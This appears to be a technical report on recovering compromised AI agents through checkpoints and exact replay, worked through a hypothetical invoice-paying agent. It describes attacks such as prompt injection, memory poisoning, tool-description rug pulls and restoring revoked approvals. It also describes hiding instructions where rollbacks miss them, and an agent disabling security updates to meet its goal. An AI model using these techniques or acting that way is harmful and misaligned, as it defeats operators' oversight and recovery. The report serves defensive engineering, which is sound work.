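# Recovering AI agent systems after compromise: restoring checkpoints and replaying recorded actions

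## What an AI agent's state consists of and how it can be compromised

Recovery after compromise is the part of computer security concerned with returning a system to a condition its owner can rely on after an attack has succeeded. For an AI agent, the usual method is to load an earlier saved state and rerun the agent on a record of the inputs it has received since.

An agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The software gives the model a task and a list of tools, carries out the tool calls the model writes, returns the results and calls the model again, until the model finishes the task. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), similarly describes an agent as at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. Engineers also call this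 software the harness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses that word for all code that runs between one model call and the next.

An agent that forgot everything after each task would hardly need recovery, because ending the task would usually end the attacker's control. Many agents now keep what they learn for weeks, but methods for repairing this stored state lag behind methods for using it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works on such systems and counts 269 that deal with retrieving stored state and 27 that offer any way of rolling it back.

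### Where the state lives

The model's weights normally stay fixed while the agent works, so any information the agent picks up is stored elsewhere. The table lists these places, using the example of a hypothetical agent that reads and pays a company's supplier invoices.

| Part of the state | In the invoice agent | Who stores it | After a restart of the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The language model itself | The model's provider, or the company if it runs its own model | Unchanged |
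| System prompt and tool descriptions | Standing instructions; the text that explains the payment tool to the model | The company; outside tool providers supply their own descriptions | The harness loads them again, in whatever version it then finds |
| Conversation context | The current invoice and recent tool results | The harness, with a cache on the server that runs the model | Lost, unless the harness saved a transcript |
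| Long-term memory and learned skills | Notes on suppliers; a routine for matching invoices to orders | A database or files that the harness reads and writes | Survives |
| Workspace files and processes | Downloaded documents; a running script | The machine or sandbox in which the agent works | Files survive if the disk does; processes stop |
| Credentials and permissions | The key to the bank's interface; an approval for one payment | A secrets store or the harness's own records | Survive until they expire or someone revokes them |
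| Other agents | A second agent that keeps supplier records | Their own harnesses | Carry on, with whatever they took from this agent |
| Outside services | The bank, the mail server | Their owners | Unaffected |

Data derived from the context, seemingly the most short-lived entry, can remain on the server after a call ends, although the context itself in principle vanishes then. The server often keeps the KV cache, which stores the results of the model's computation on the text so far, so that the model need not process the same text again. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit in which cache left over from an abandoned branch of a run changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the harness had dropped the abandoned text from its request. Restarting the harness does not necessarily clear the cache from the server.

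The agent runs stored skills as procedures instead of weighing them as evidence, as it does with remembered facts. Ding and colleagues therefore set a higher bar for authorising and reversing skills.

The harness keeps copying material from one place to another. When the context grows too long, it replaces older turns with a summary, which is called compaction. It also writes extracts to memory, loads them into later prompts, and hands parts of a task to other agents. A sentence from a web page can therefore end up in a summary, a memory entry and a step in a plan. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, tested the effect of deleting only the memory entry. The agents leaked the deleted information at rates between 86% and 100%, exactly as often as without the deletion.

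### The state formula

One formula covers all these parts. If sₜ is the agent's whole state after step t, then

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ, ξₜ)

Here x is the input that the step receives, such as a user's request or a message from another agent. The variable ξ (xi) is everything in the step that could have turned out differently, namely the words the model sampled and the results the tools returned. The function f is fixed and consists of the model's weights and the harness code.

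The notation follows *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes each event as an operation together with the chance factors ξ that determine its outcome. Yao and colleagues use nearly the same equation but count tool results as inputs. This report treats tool results as part of ξ, including any document the agent opens with a tool. The choice matters little as long as the log records both the inputs and ξ.

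A checkpoint is a saved copy of chosen parts of some state sₜ. It can hold as little as the conversation or as much as a whole machine, and its recovery boundary separates what it restores from what it leaves alone. Rehydration means building a running agent from that copy. The harness either starts the parts outside the boundary afresh or uses them as they currently are. A rollback replaces s₁₀₀, for example, with an earlier state such as s₄₀ and drops steps 41 to 100 from the agent's history, but the outside world stays at step 100. Wu and colleagues stress that the result can combine parts from different moments that never existed together in the original run.

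The harness can run the agent forward again in two ways. In a faithful replay, it feeds back the recorded x and ξ of every step, and with the same f the agent arrives at the same s₁₀₀. This repeats any bad decisions along the way, so a faithful replay helps investigators but does not by itself undo the compromise. In re-execution, the harness runs each step live, so the model samples again, the tools really act, and ξ takes new values. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with five other cyber agencies, warns that agents may act differently even on prompts that look identical. Re-executing fifty uncompromised steps may therefore give a somewhat different result at each step than the original run did.

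### Ways in

An agent is compromised when someone without authority, or a fault, steers what it does. The compromise can enter through any term of the formula.

An attacker can carry out prompt injection without access to the company's machines, by placing instructions in text that the agent will read. The model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so it may follow the attacker's instructions. The Australian guidance gives the example of a phishing email that causes a mail-reading agent to download malware. *ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a less conspicuous attack, in which the attacker controlled a service that publishes security advisories and added to one advisory a request that the agent include its current work in its next query. In all ten trials on an unprotected harness, the request was still in the agent's persistent state after the attack,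 where it could influence later work.

Memory poisoning persists, unlike an ordinary injection, because the harmful text goes into a store that the agent will consult in later sessions, when the original document is no longer in view. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attacks by the access they require. One attack, which requires direct write access to the store, succeeded over 80% of the time after poisoning less than 0.1% of it. Another works through ordinary queries to the agent, and a third only requires that the agent visit a manipulated web page.

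The benchmark *MemSecBench* (2026) tracked poisoned content through 24 combinations of model, harness and memory system. On average, the agent stored the content in 84.2% of attacks, later recalled it in 76.1%, and let it influence a decision in 53.7%. The attack caused the intended damage in 50.3% of cases. The largest drop came when the agent decided whether to rely on what it had recalled. Attacks that fail at this late stage still leave the poisoned content in memory.

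Attackers can also compromise an agent through its tool descriptions, because the model uses them to plan its actions. In a "rug pull", an outside provider registers a harmless description, waits for approval and then changes it. Jin and colleagues hid an instruction in a code-review tool's description that directed the agent to copy internal notes into its request. The unprotected agent did so in five of ten trials.

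In one study, the most successful attack used no malicious text. A company's memory file had once approved an outside vendor for security reviews, and a later version withdrew the approval. The attacker, who had access to the storage, stopped the agent and restored the old version. In all ten trials, the agent then sent a confidential patch to the vendor. Every line of the restored file was genuine, so a filter for suspicious content would find nothing. An attacker who steals an agent's credentials can do comparable damage by acting under its name.

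An attacker may also change f by poisoning the training data or planting a backdoor in the model's weights. Restoring a checkpoint of the conversation or the memory does not remove this fault.

Finally, an agent may act against its instructions with no attacker present. NIST treats this as a separate class of risk, alongside hostile data and backdoored models. The Australian guidance gives the example of an agent that must maximise a server's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. It recommends rolling an agent back to known-good behaviour when it becomes unpredictable. That should help if the cause is something the agent accumulated, but if the cause is the model's own tendencies, the restored agent will still have them. Faults in the harness can also make an agent break its instructions. In one test suite that Shah and Kathrotia cite, compaction kept on average only 17%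 of the constraints that users had set. An invoice agent could lose the rule "telephone before paying a new account" in this way.

### A compromise in a hundred steps

Suppose that the invoice agent runs for 100 steps and that its harness saves a checkpoint every 20.

- **Step 47:** the agent opens a supplier's document in which an attacker has planted new bank details and a request to remember them.
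- **Step 52:** the agent writes a memory note from the document.
- **Step 70:** a second agent, which keeps the supplier records, copies the note into its own memory.
- **Step 83:** the invoice agent relies on the note and pays an invoice to the wrong account.
- **Step 100:** an alarm reports the payment.

The document is the root of the compromise, and everything derived from it, directly or through other items, is its descendant. Nine of the 60 steps after checkpoint 40 descend from the document, including the step that read it. The other 51 are ordinary work on other invoices.

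The figure of nine assumes that the harness handles each invoice in a fresh context and records which stored items went into it, a record called provenance. Without this record, Yao and colleagues argue, an operator cannot certify anything from step 47 onward, because each step reads the whole state left by the step before it. All 54 steps from 47 to 100 would then be suspect. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add that a false memory can cause an action without giving real support for it. An auditor who asks only which evidence justified the payment may therefore miss the note that caused it.

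The gap of 17 steps between payment and alarm is also plausible. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an intruder approving payments through a procurement agent. Because the agent acts under its own trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

After a crash, the operator can presume that the last saved state is good. If the server had merely lost power at step 95, the operator would load checkpoint 80 and repeat fifteen steps. After this compromise, the newest checkpoints aren't safe to load, because checkpoints 60, 80 and 100 all contain the note from step 52 and would restore the attacker's bank details. An operator could easily choose checkpoint 80 by mistake, since it comes before the bad payment and the alarm reported only that payment. The operator has to trace the payment back to step 47 to see that checkpoint 40 is the right choice. If the attacker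 could reach the storage, the checkpoints and the log may have been altered too.

### The aims of recovery

Recovery has to remove the attacker's influence, keep the honest work and cause no new harm. Yao and colleagues define the first aim as making the recovered agent behave like an identical agent that never saw the harmful content. This is a much stricter standard than the absence of a particular string. In one of their tests, after they removed a withdrawn preference from the source text, the agent still acted on it in 80% of episodes without ever writing it out.

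Wiping everything would easily meet that standard, but it would also erase 51 good steps and whatever the agent had learned before them. Keeping good work seems to be harder than removing the poison. In *MemSecBench*, 86.3% of successfully poisoned cases passed the check that the poison was gone, but only 62.5% passed the check that harmless memories were still there. Harmful and harmless memories can even come from the same source. Uyar's *Selective Revocation and Replay* describes an agent that read one malicious travel file and stored both an instruction to consult a restricted document and a harmless fact about reimbursement that a later task needed.

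*memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, includes a test that accounts for this tension. The test takes the harmonic mean of poison removed and useful memory kept, then multiplies it by a measure of whether the poison stays away. Doing nothing and erasing the store both score zero. The last factor matters for the invoice agent because the second agent still has its copy of the note from step 70 and could pass it back.

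Restoring a checkpoint can cause new harm, mainly because the checkpoint doesn't cover the outside world. An agent restored to step 40 has no record of the invoices it paid after that step and may pay them again. Wu and colleagues produced such a double payment on LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. Restoring the agent's memory also doesn't return the money sent to the attacker at step 83, which the agent's owner has to get back from the bank or write off. Uyar leaves these external effects out of scope.

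## Saving an agent's state and building it up again

An operator returning the invoice agent to step 40 can restore only what its harness saved at that step. Some harnesses save the conversation, others copy the agent's files, and a few services copy the agent's whole machine. Engineers built nearly all of these mechanisms to recover from crashes and honest mistakes.

### Three kinds of checkpoint

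Wu, Li and colleagues examined twelve systems that save and restore agents. They found three common recovery boundaries: the framework's own records, the workspace files, and the whole sandbox or virtual machine. The table shows the documented behaviour of five of the systems.

| System | When it saves | What it writes | What it leaves out | How long it keeps checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (framework) | After each step of the workflow | Messages, intermediate results, the operations due next | Files, running programs, the separate long-term memory store | No limit by default |
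| CrewAI (framework) | When a task finishes; developers can add other triggers | Settings and inputs, task progress and outputs, the agents' memory | Files, running programs | Developers can set a maximum number |
| Hermes (workspace) | Before file writes and commands it recognises as destructive, once a user switches checkpoints on | Project files of up to 10 MB each | Larger files, running programs, most of the conversation | 20 per project and 500 MB in total, by default |
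| Cline (workspace) | After file changes and terminal commands | All files in the workspace, linked to a point in the task history | Running programs, installed system software, files elsewhere | No limit by default |
| E2B (whole sandbox) | When the developer's code requests it | The file system and memory, including running programs | Everything outside the sandbox | Until someone deletes them |

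LangGraph, made by the company LangChain, treats an agent's workflow as a graph in which each node is an operation, such as a model call or a tool call. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers* documentation, a workflow with two nodes in a row produces four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each node. When an operator resumes from an earlier checkpoint, LangGraph skips the nodes before it and runs the later ones again. LangChain calls this replay, but it is re-execution, because the model and outside services give new responses.

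CrewAI, which coordinates several agents with assigned roles, doesn't repeat tasks that the checkpoint lists as complete. This saves work after a crash, but after a compromise it also keeps whatever a poisoned task produced before the checkpoint.

A framework checkpoint may not include long-term memory. LangChain's *Persistence* describes the conversation's checkpoints and the long-term memory store as two separate systems. If the invoice agent worked this way, loading checkpoint 40 would restore the conversation to step 40, but the false supplier note from step 52 would stay in the store.

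The latest checkpoint may also not be on disk when the next step begins. LangGraph has three options for writing checkpoints: only at the end of a run, in the background during the next step, or synchronously. LangChain's *Durability* explains that in the Python version, the synchronous setting finishes the write before the next step starts. In the JavaScript version, later steps can start before the write finishes even with the synchronous setting, so a crash can still lose recent checkpoints. An invoice agent could then make a payment before the harness has stored the state that led to it.

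The workspace systems were made mainly for coding agents. Hermes and Cline keep their copies in a Git repository separate from the project's own version history. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. Hermes restores the files but removes only the most recent turn of the conversation, so an agent rolled back many steps would still see most of the later conversation, including any text an attacker had put there. Claude Code's rewind function is also a workspace system. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such functions miss installed packages, background processes and files changed by shell commands.

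E2B rents out sandboxes, which are isolated virtual machines for agents. To save one, E2B briefly pauses it, copies its files and memory, and lets it continue. To restore it, the developer starts one or more new sandboxes from the copy. The copy may not include the agent's conversation, because some agents run outside the sandbox and only send it commands. Their conversations need a separate checkpoint.

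Depending on its settings, a restore can also recover less than the checkpoint contains. On the programming platform Replit, a checkpoint includes the project's files, the conversation, the agent's memory and the database. But according to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects it, and a live production database needs a separate procedure.

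### How much a checkpoint has to contain

Wu, Chang and colleagues tested how well agents recover from partial checkpoints. They took 50 tasks that an agent had already solved in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and interrupted each at a random point. With only the conversation restored, 6% of the tasks succeeded by replaying the recorded actions, and 28% succeeded when a live model carried on and could repair some of the damage. Restoring the files as well raised the success rate to 48% for replay but only to 34% for the live model. The live agent sometimes noticed something missing and tried to fix it, which took the run further off course.

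Saving the files and conversation was enough for every task in a second benchmark, SWE-bench, where agents fix faults in software projects. Those tasks rarely depend on a program running in the background. The invoice agent's work is probably similar, since it uses documents and stored records. A checkpoint of its conversation, files and memory would likely be enough, without a copy of the whole machine.

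### From a checkpoint to a running agent

Rehydration takes seven steps, whichever kind of checkpoint the operator uses:

1. Stop the agent, along with its scripts and any scheduled job that would start it again.
2. Choose the checkpoint. For the invoice agent this is checkpoint 40, the last one before the attacker's document.
3. Load the files and the memory, before any restored program starts to use them.
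4. Rebuild the context. The harness combines the saved conversation with the system prompt and with whatever it retrieves from memory.
5. Reconnect the tools and fetch their descriptions again.
6. Supply the credentials.
7. Resume the run.

Unsaved state returns mainly at step 4, when the harness fills the context from every source it normally uses. Any source outside the recovery boundary still has its present contents. In the LangGraph arrangement above, the restored invoice agent would look up the supplier and receive the note from step 52, twelve steps after the checkpoint the operator restored. Tool descriptions can also be newer than the checkpoint, because an outside provider may have changed them. The operator therefore needs a list of everything the harness reads at steps 4 and 5, with the date of each item.

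Credentials need separate treatment because a full copy of a disk usually contains them. The documentation for Crabbox, a tool for running code on rented cloud machines, warns that its checkpoints may include secrets. On one of the cloud services Crabbox supports, users can't delete a snapshot, which expires only 30 days after it was created or last used. The documentation therefore advises replacing any secret the snapshot may have captured. Replacing credentials is safer after any compromise, because the attacker may have copied the old ones. Restoring can also revive an approval that the agent has already used, an attack that *Resume Means Resume* (2026) calls "Authority Resurrection". *ACRFence* (2026) proposes a check that warns the agent before it reuses such a credential.

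### Making frequent checkpoints cheap

Copying a whole sandbox after every step is slow, especially when many agents share a server. Wu, Chang and colleagues found that it made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long when 96 sandboxes shared one machine. Most of the copying was unnecessary, because over 75% of the agents' turns, such as those that only read a file, changed nothing that a later recovery would need.

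Their system, Crab, skips those turns. It places a relay between the agent and the model, and treats each new request as a sign that the previous tool calls have finished. A monitor in the operating system then checks which files and processes have changed since the last checkpoint. Crab copies only the kind of state that changed while the model generates its answer, and holds the answer until the copy is complete. On 2,063 turns that the researchers labelled by hand, the monitor missed no changes to files or processes.

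Half of Crab's checkpoints took 0.1 seconds or less, and 99% took no more than a second. File copies took tens of milliseconds. Process copies took 0.7 to 1 second, and they grow with the memory in use. The researchers put that memory at about 185 MB for an idle agent framework and over 4 GB when tools are busy. Every task recovered correctly after one crash, and total running time stayed within 1.9% of an uninterrupted run.

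If the agent runs inside its sandbox, Crab ignores changes in the agent's own process in deciding whether a turn needs a checkpoint, since nearly every turn makes some. The restored process can therefore be a few turns behind the restored files. When the process repeats its earlier requests to the model, Crab answers with the recorded outputs until the process catches up with the files, in a short faithful replay. The monitor covers only the sandbox, so if the invoice agent kept its notes in a remote database, Crab would probably treat step 52 as a turn that needed no checkpoint.

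Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) made checkpoints smaller with *DeltaBox*. In the coding runs they analysed, an average step changed 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of the file system. At each checkpoint, DeltaBox makes the current layer of files read-only and puts later changes in a new layer on top. It also keeps a frozen duplicate of the process, which shares all unchanged memory with the original. To restore a checkpoint, it switches to the older file layers and starts a new process from the frozen one.

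DeltaBox took 10.83 milliseconds on average to make a checkpoint, all of it while the agent was waiting for the model, and 1.86 milliseconds to restore one. E2B's software, running on the researchers' own server, took 1,072 and 425 milliseconds. DeltaBox is faster partly because it saves less than a full machine copy does. A rollback leaves the operating system's kernel, the network relay and all files outside the managed task folder unchanged. The frozen processes also take up memory, which grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints when DeltaBox deleted none. DeltaBox can move older checkpoints to disk, and restoring one from there takes 9.29 milliseconds.

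DeltaBox is mainly meant to let an agent try several solutions and return to the most promising point. Its clean-up therefore deletes checkpoints that the search can no longer return to, though an investigator might want them.

### Carrying lessons across a rewind

An agent that returns to an earlier state loses the record of why it had to return, and may repeat the mistake. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the agent leave itself a note. The system saves the context and the workspace together at every model call. A stuck agent can request a list of up to 80 earlier points, choose one, and write down what it has learned, such as which assumption proved false. The system then starts a new process with the recorded conversation and files, and adds all notes so far as a system message, which is normally reserved for the developer's instructions.

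The researchers tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks, each with an ordered list of hidden checks. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it could only continue from its current state, 78.0% when it started over with notes on earlier failures, and 87.8% with AgentRewind. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini completed 33.7%, 43.1% and 51.2% in the same order, but the difference between starting over and using AgentRewind was not statistically significant for this model.

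In one task, the agent ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote six test files it was supposed to preserve. It rolled back to just before that command, kept its earlier repairs, and used its note to choose the right setting. An agent that continued without rolling back could recreate similar files but not the originals.

GPT-5.4's success rate fell when any one of the design's three parts was removed, to 65.9% when the system didn't restore the context, 51.2% when it dropped the notes, and 43.9% when it didn't restore the workspace. The last two rates are lower than when the system never returned to an earlier state.

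But after a compromise, the note can carry the attack into the restored state. If the invoice agent rewound to step 40 after the alarm, it would write its note while the attacker's bank details were still in its memory, and might record that the supplier has a new account. The system would then present the note as a system message, giving the attacker's claim more authority than it had in the original document. The agent also chooses how far to go back, and an agent that believes the false details has no reason to go back to before step 47. Zhuang and colleagues tested only failed tasks, with no attacker.

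An operator could instead write the note from records that the agent does not control, and include only checkable facts, such as which invoices the bank has paid. The 78.0% result gives some idea of how useful such outside notes can be, since a program compiled the notes in that case from the test results. But that method also discarded all finished work, so its lower score doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the notes. A program that includes extracts from the log may also copy an attacker's words into the note.

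### How often to save

The interval between checkpoints determines how much work a crash destroys. It matters much less after a compromise, as the invoice agent example shows. The table compares a crash during step 95 with an alarm at step 100 that is traced to the document opened at step 47. The storage column is based on an assumed full copy of 185 MB at each checkpoint, which is the memory an agent framework uses at rest, and excludes files.

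| Checkpoint every | Steps to repeat after the crash | Last clean checkpoint | Steps dropped after the compromise | Honest steps among them | Storage for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | 46 | 54 | 45 | 18.5 GB |
| 5 steps | 5 | 45 | 55 | 46 | 3.7 GB |
| 20 steps | 15 | 40 | 60 | 51 | 0.9 GB |
| 50 steps | 45 | None, so a fresh start | 100 | 91 | 0.4 GB |

Saving at every step instead of every twentieth would cut the steps lost to the crash from 15 to one. It would cut those lost to the compromise only from 60 to 54, because 54 steps passed between the attacker's document and the alarm. Saving only the changes would limit the extra storage. At DeltaBox's average of 12.2% per step, a hundred checkpoints would take about 2.3 GB.

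How long the harness keeps its checkpoints matters more here. If it saved at every step and kept the latest 20, as Hermes does by default, the oldest checkpoint at step 100 would be from step 81, long after the attack. Twenty checkpoints taken every 20 steps would reach back 380 steps. A sensible compromise is to keep many recent checkpoints for crashes and a few old ones for attacks discovered late.

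Long delays between an error and the visible failure are common even without an attacker. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the causes of 95 failed agent runs. In the 88 runs for which they measured position, the first error typically came 18% of the way through, and the median gap before the visible failure was 67% of the run.

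### When an attacker may have shaped the checkpoint

Automatic recovery becomes risky once an attacker may have influenced the saved state. After an error, LangGraph normally continues by loading the latest checkpoint. An evaluation tool from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, does the same when it retries a crashed test. If the invoice agent crashed at any time after step 60, such a harness would load the false bank details. Protection against tampering would not prevent this, because the details were already in the checkpoint when the harness saved it. The operator should therefore switch off automatic resumption as soon as they have reason to suspect an attack.

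A more complete checkpoint can be riskier to restore after an attack. A copy of the whole machine brings back every running program, which is what the operator wants after a crash, but that includes any program an attacker started before the checkpoint. A service like E2B could then launch the attacker's program in many sandboxes at once. Unless the checkpoint clearly predates the attack, it is safer to build a new machine from trusted software and load only the data the agent needs.

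Gaps in coverage also matter more, because an attacker can choose where to hide something. Hermes skips files over 10 MB, DeltaBox leaves files outside the task folder alone, and AgentRewind doesn't restore certain configuration files and secrets. An attacker who controls an agent with access to those places could leave instructions there that survive a rollback. With Hermes, the attacker might also make the agent change files over 20 turns, so that new checkpoints replace the last clean one.

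Finally, the restored agent may meet the cause of the failure again. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, and a restored agent would have repeated it. The invoice agent has the same problem if the supplier's document is still in its inbox. It would open the document again at step 47 if it were restored to step 40, so the operator has to remove the document before the agent resumes.

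## Recording a run and replaying it exactly

Before removing the document, the operator has to know which document it was and what the agent did with it. The checkpoints alone don't show this, because checkpoint 40 predates the document and checkpoint 60 already contains the note. A faithful replay can rebuild the steps in between if the harness kept a complete log.

### The principle

An operator who has s₄₀ and a log of every later x and ξ can use the formula sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ, ξₜ) to compute s₄₁, s₄₂, and so on up to s₁₀₀. The log doesn't have to contain these states, because ordinary program code gives the same result whenever it runs on the same data.

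ReVirt, a system from 2002, applied this principle to break-ins. It ran an operating system inside a virtual machine and kept the logging software outside, so an intruder who took over the operating system still couldn't stop the logging. ReVirt saved a copy of the virtual disk, then logged data from outside the virtual machine, such as keystrokes and network packets. It also logged the exact moment of each interrupt, a signal that makes the processor break off its current work. It didn't log reads from the virtual disk, since the replay would rebuild the disk's contents.

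In one test, ReVirt replayed a run of 15 million system calls and 55,000 interrupts without any deviation. Logging added at most 8% to the running time, and a day of ordinary desktop use produced 0.2 GB of logs. ReVirt's developers broke into their own machine through a flaw that could be exploited only with the right timing. The replay reproduced the attack, and they could stop the replay at any point to inspect files and processes. But if they ran a new command inside the replayed machine, they couldn't continue the replay from there, because the logged positions no longer matched the machine's altered state.

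The debugging tool rr applies the principle to individual Linux programs. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes the method as drawing a boundary around some state and computation, then recording every input that crosses the boundary and every source of nondeterminism inside it. rr draws this boundary around a group of processes and leaves the operating system's kernel outside. During a replay, rr copies the recorded results into the program's memory at the points where the operating system originally put them, instead of opening files or sending data again. Recording adds little time for programs that do little in parallel. According to rr's website, some Firefox test suites take only 1.2 times as long to run when recorded.

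However, rr assumes that the recorded program won't try to interfere with the recording. O'Callahan and colleagues note that rr even leaves an opening through which a malicious program could escape its sandbox. An attacker may be steering an agent, so the agent's recorder should run somewhere the agent's tools can't reach, as ReVirt's did.

### What an agent's log has to contain

An agent's recorder can place its boundary around the harness alone, leaving the model and the tools outside and treating their answers as part of ξ. Replay then doesn't have to rerun the model, because the log already contains the model's output. The table lists what the log must contain.

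| Log entry | In the invoice agent | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Each full request to the model, including system prompt, tool descriptions and settings | Everything in the model's context at step 83, including the supplier note | Investigators can't tell what the payment decision was based on |
| The model's output | The call to the payment tool | Someone has to call the model again, and it may decide differently |
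| Tool results | The text of the supplier's document; the bank's confirmation | The document may have changed or disappeared since |
| Clock readings | Today's date, which determines whether an invoice is overdue | The harness may follow a different path |
| Random values | The reference number of a payment | Later steps look for a payment under the wrong number |
| Versions of the model, harness and tools | The harness release that ran steps 41 to 100 | The replay may use a different f |

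*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) also advises recording the code that interprets the model's output and the rule for when the agent should stop. It recommends recording both the settings a developer requested and those the harness sent to the model's provider, in case they differ.

Clock readings and random values are easy to miss when recording a run, because any line of code can fetch one without using a tool. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system in which an agent's code must take the time from logged events and new identifiers from a generator that produces the same sequence on every replay. ActiveGraph doesn't check the code in advance, but in a strict replay it compares each new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference, which exposes code that read the clock directly.

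Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured how much a missing random value can affect a replay. They took 71 failed runs of a GPT-4o agent in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for messages, mail, music and similar tasks, and reran the agent's recorded code in fresh copies of AppWorld. The model's decisions therefore came from the record, while the apps ran live. A run counted as reproduced if the printed outputs, database changes and test results all matched the original in two separate attempts.

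With the original runs' declared settings, 42 of the 71 runs met this standard. The number rose to 68 when the researchers also reset the random-number generator before every interaction. Most of the additional failures under the first method were superficial. In 25 of its 29 failed runs, the first difference was in the text of a login token, a temporary pass whose expiry time is partly random. When the researchers ignored printed text, the first method reproduced 66 runs and the second reproduced 70. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless the researchers list what they compared.

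Even a replay that passes every check can differ in ways that matter later. In one case, both methods gave the same outputs and database contents, but one replay had received 20 different login tokens and the other had received the same token every time. Liu and Lu then logged out with the latest token and tried to use the first one. It still worked in the replay with different tokens, where it could add a playlist, but the app refused it in the other replay because it was the token they had just cancelled. An operator who plans to resume the agent from a replayed state has to allow for such differences, though they would hardly matter to an investigator who only wants to see what happened.

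### Matching requests to recorded answers

During a replay, the harness runs as usual, and the replayer has to find the recorded answer to each request the harness sends. The simplest way is to return the answers in their original order. ActiveGraph instead computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the whole model request, including the system prompt, messages, model name and tool definitions. For a tool call, it uses the tool's name and a hash of the arguments. The replayer returns a recorded answer only if the fingerprints match.

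An agent can make the same request several times in a run and get different answers. The replayer in Bernstein's *deterministic replay* documentation keeps a queue for each distinct request to the model and returns the answers in the order it recorded them. If the agent makes the request more often than in the original run, the replay has diverged. The same rule would suit tool calls. For example, the invoice agent might ask the bank for the account balance before and after a payment, and the replay has to return two different amounts.

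A single changed character in a request prevents its fingerprint from matching. If the harness writes the current time into every prompt and the replayer doesn't supply the recorded time, no request will match. *Replayable Financial Agents* therefore calls for an explicit rule on unmatched requests. ActiveGraph has a strict mode, which stops with an error, and a permissive mode, which sends the request to the live model and logs the new answer. Strict mode is safer for investigating a compromise because a permissive replay could mix new decisions with the original ones. If the replayer also sent unmatched tool calls to the live tools, it could make a real payment.

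### What agrepl's perfect score measures

*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, which records an agent's traffic at the network layer. A relay between the agent and the outside world saves every request and response to a file, including encrypted ones. To replay a run, agrepl restarts the agent's program, blocks all network access and answers each request from that file. Developers don't have to change the agent's code.

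In 250 replays across five kinds of workload, Mudasiru measured a fidelity of 1.0, the highest possible score. The median step took 98.3% less time than in the original run because the agent no longer had to wait for the model or outside services.

The score measures how closely each replay matches its own recording. The model does not run during the replay, so the score does not show whether it would give the same answers again. The score also does not depend on whether the original run was sound. If agrepl had recorded the invoice agent, a replay with a fidelity of 1.0 would include the attacker's document and the payment to the wrong account.

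*Proof of Execution* (2026) defines replay fidelity narrowly, as consistency with the recorded context rather than with the world at the time of the replay. It also divides what a run depends on into calculations a replayer can repeat, material it can copy, and chance events that nobody captured. Recording only network traffic is likely to miss some chance events, because a clock reading or random number from the agent's own machine never crosses the network. A harness that relies on such values could therefore diverge during a replay even if the relay saved every message.

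Like checkpoints, recordings can contain secrets, because requests to a model or a bank usually carry an access key. The recorder described in Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* removes these keys before it saves a session. The operator of the invoice agent should do the same.

### Reusing experience and resuming workflows

In some systems, "replay" means reusing a method on new tasks. *Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentRR, which records how a person or an agent completed a task and summarises the record as an "experience". An experience can be as specific as a list of clicks or as general as an outline of the procedure. An agent then follows it on similar tasks, while check functions verify, for example, that the steps are in the right order and the values are permitted. This lets a small, cheap model follow a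 procedure that a larger one worked out.

AgentRR can't rebuild s₁₀₀ because its summary leaves out most of the details. AgentRR could also spread the damage from an attack. If it summarised the invoice agent's run before anyone noticed the false payment, the attacker's account might become a fixed part of the procedure. The check functions might not catch this, since AgentRR generates them from the same record.

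Durable execution engines, such as Temporal, are closer to faithful replay. Companies use them to keep long business processes going after a crash. The engine stores the result of every completed external call. To recover, it reruns the code from the beginning, returns the stored results for the completed calls, and continues live where the record ends. This works only if the code takes the same path each time, so the engine must also record random values.

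*ACRFence* points out that such engines assume a restarted program will send the same requests as before. An agent is sure to do this only while the engine can return recorded model outputs. If the crash came after a payment but before the engine had stored its result, the model might rewrite the payment request with a different reference number, and the bank could pay twice. After an attack, a durable execution engine would also restore the false note, just as LangGraph's automatic recovery would.

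### Why the same prompt can give a different answer

An operator without a recorded output has to call the model again, and the new output may differ even if the temperature is set to zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, which is a word or part of a word. At zero, the model's software always picks the most probable next token. *Deterministic Replay* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't promise identical results in its documentation even at this setting, and that OpenAI doesn't guarantee them when a developer sets a fixed random seed.

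The main reason is rounding. Suppose a computer rounds every number to three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, the result rounds back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up long lists of numbers with limited precision, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result.

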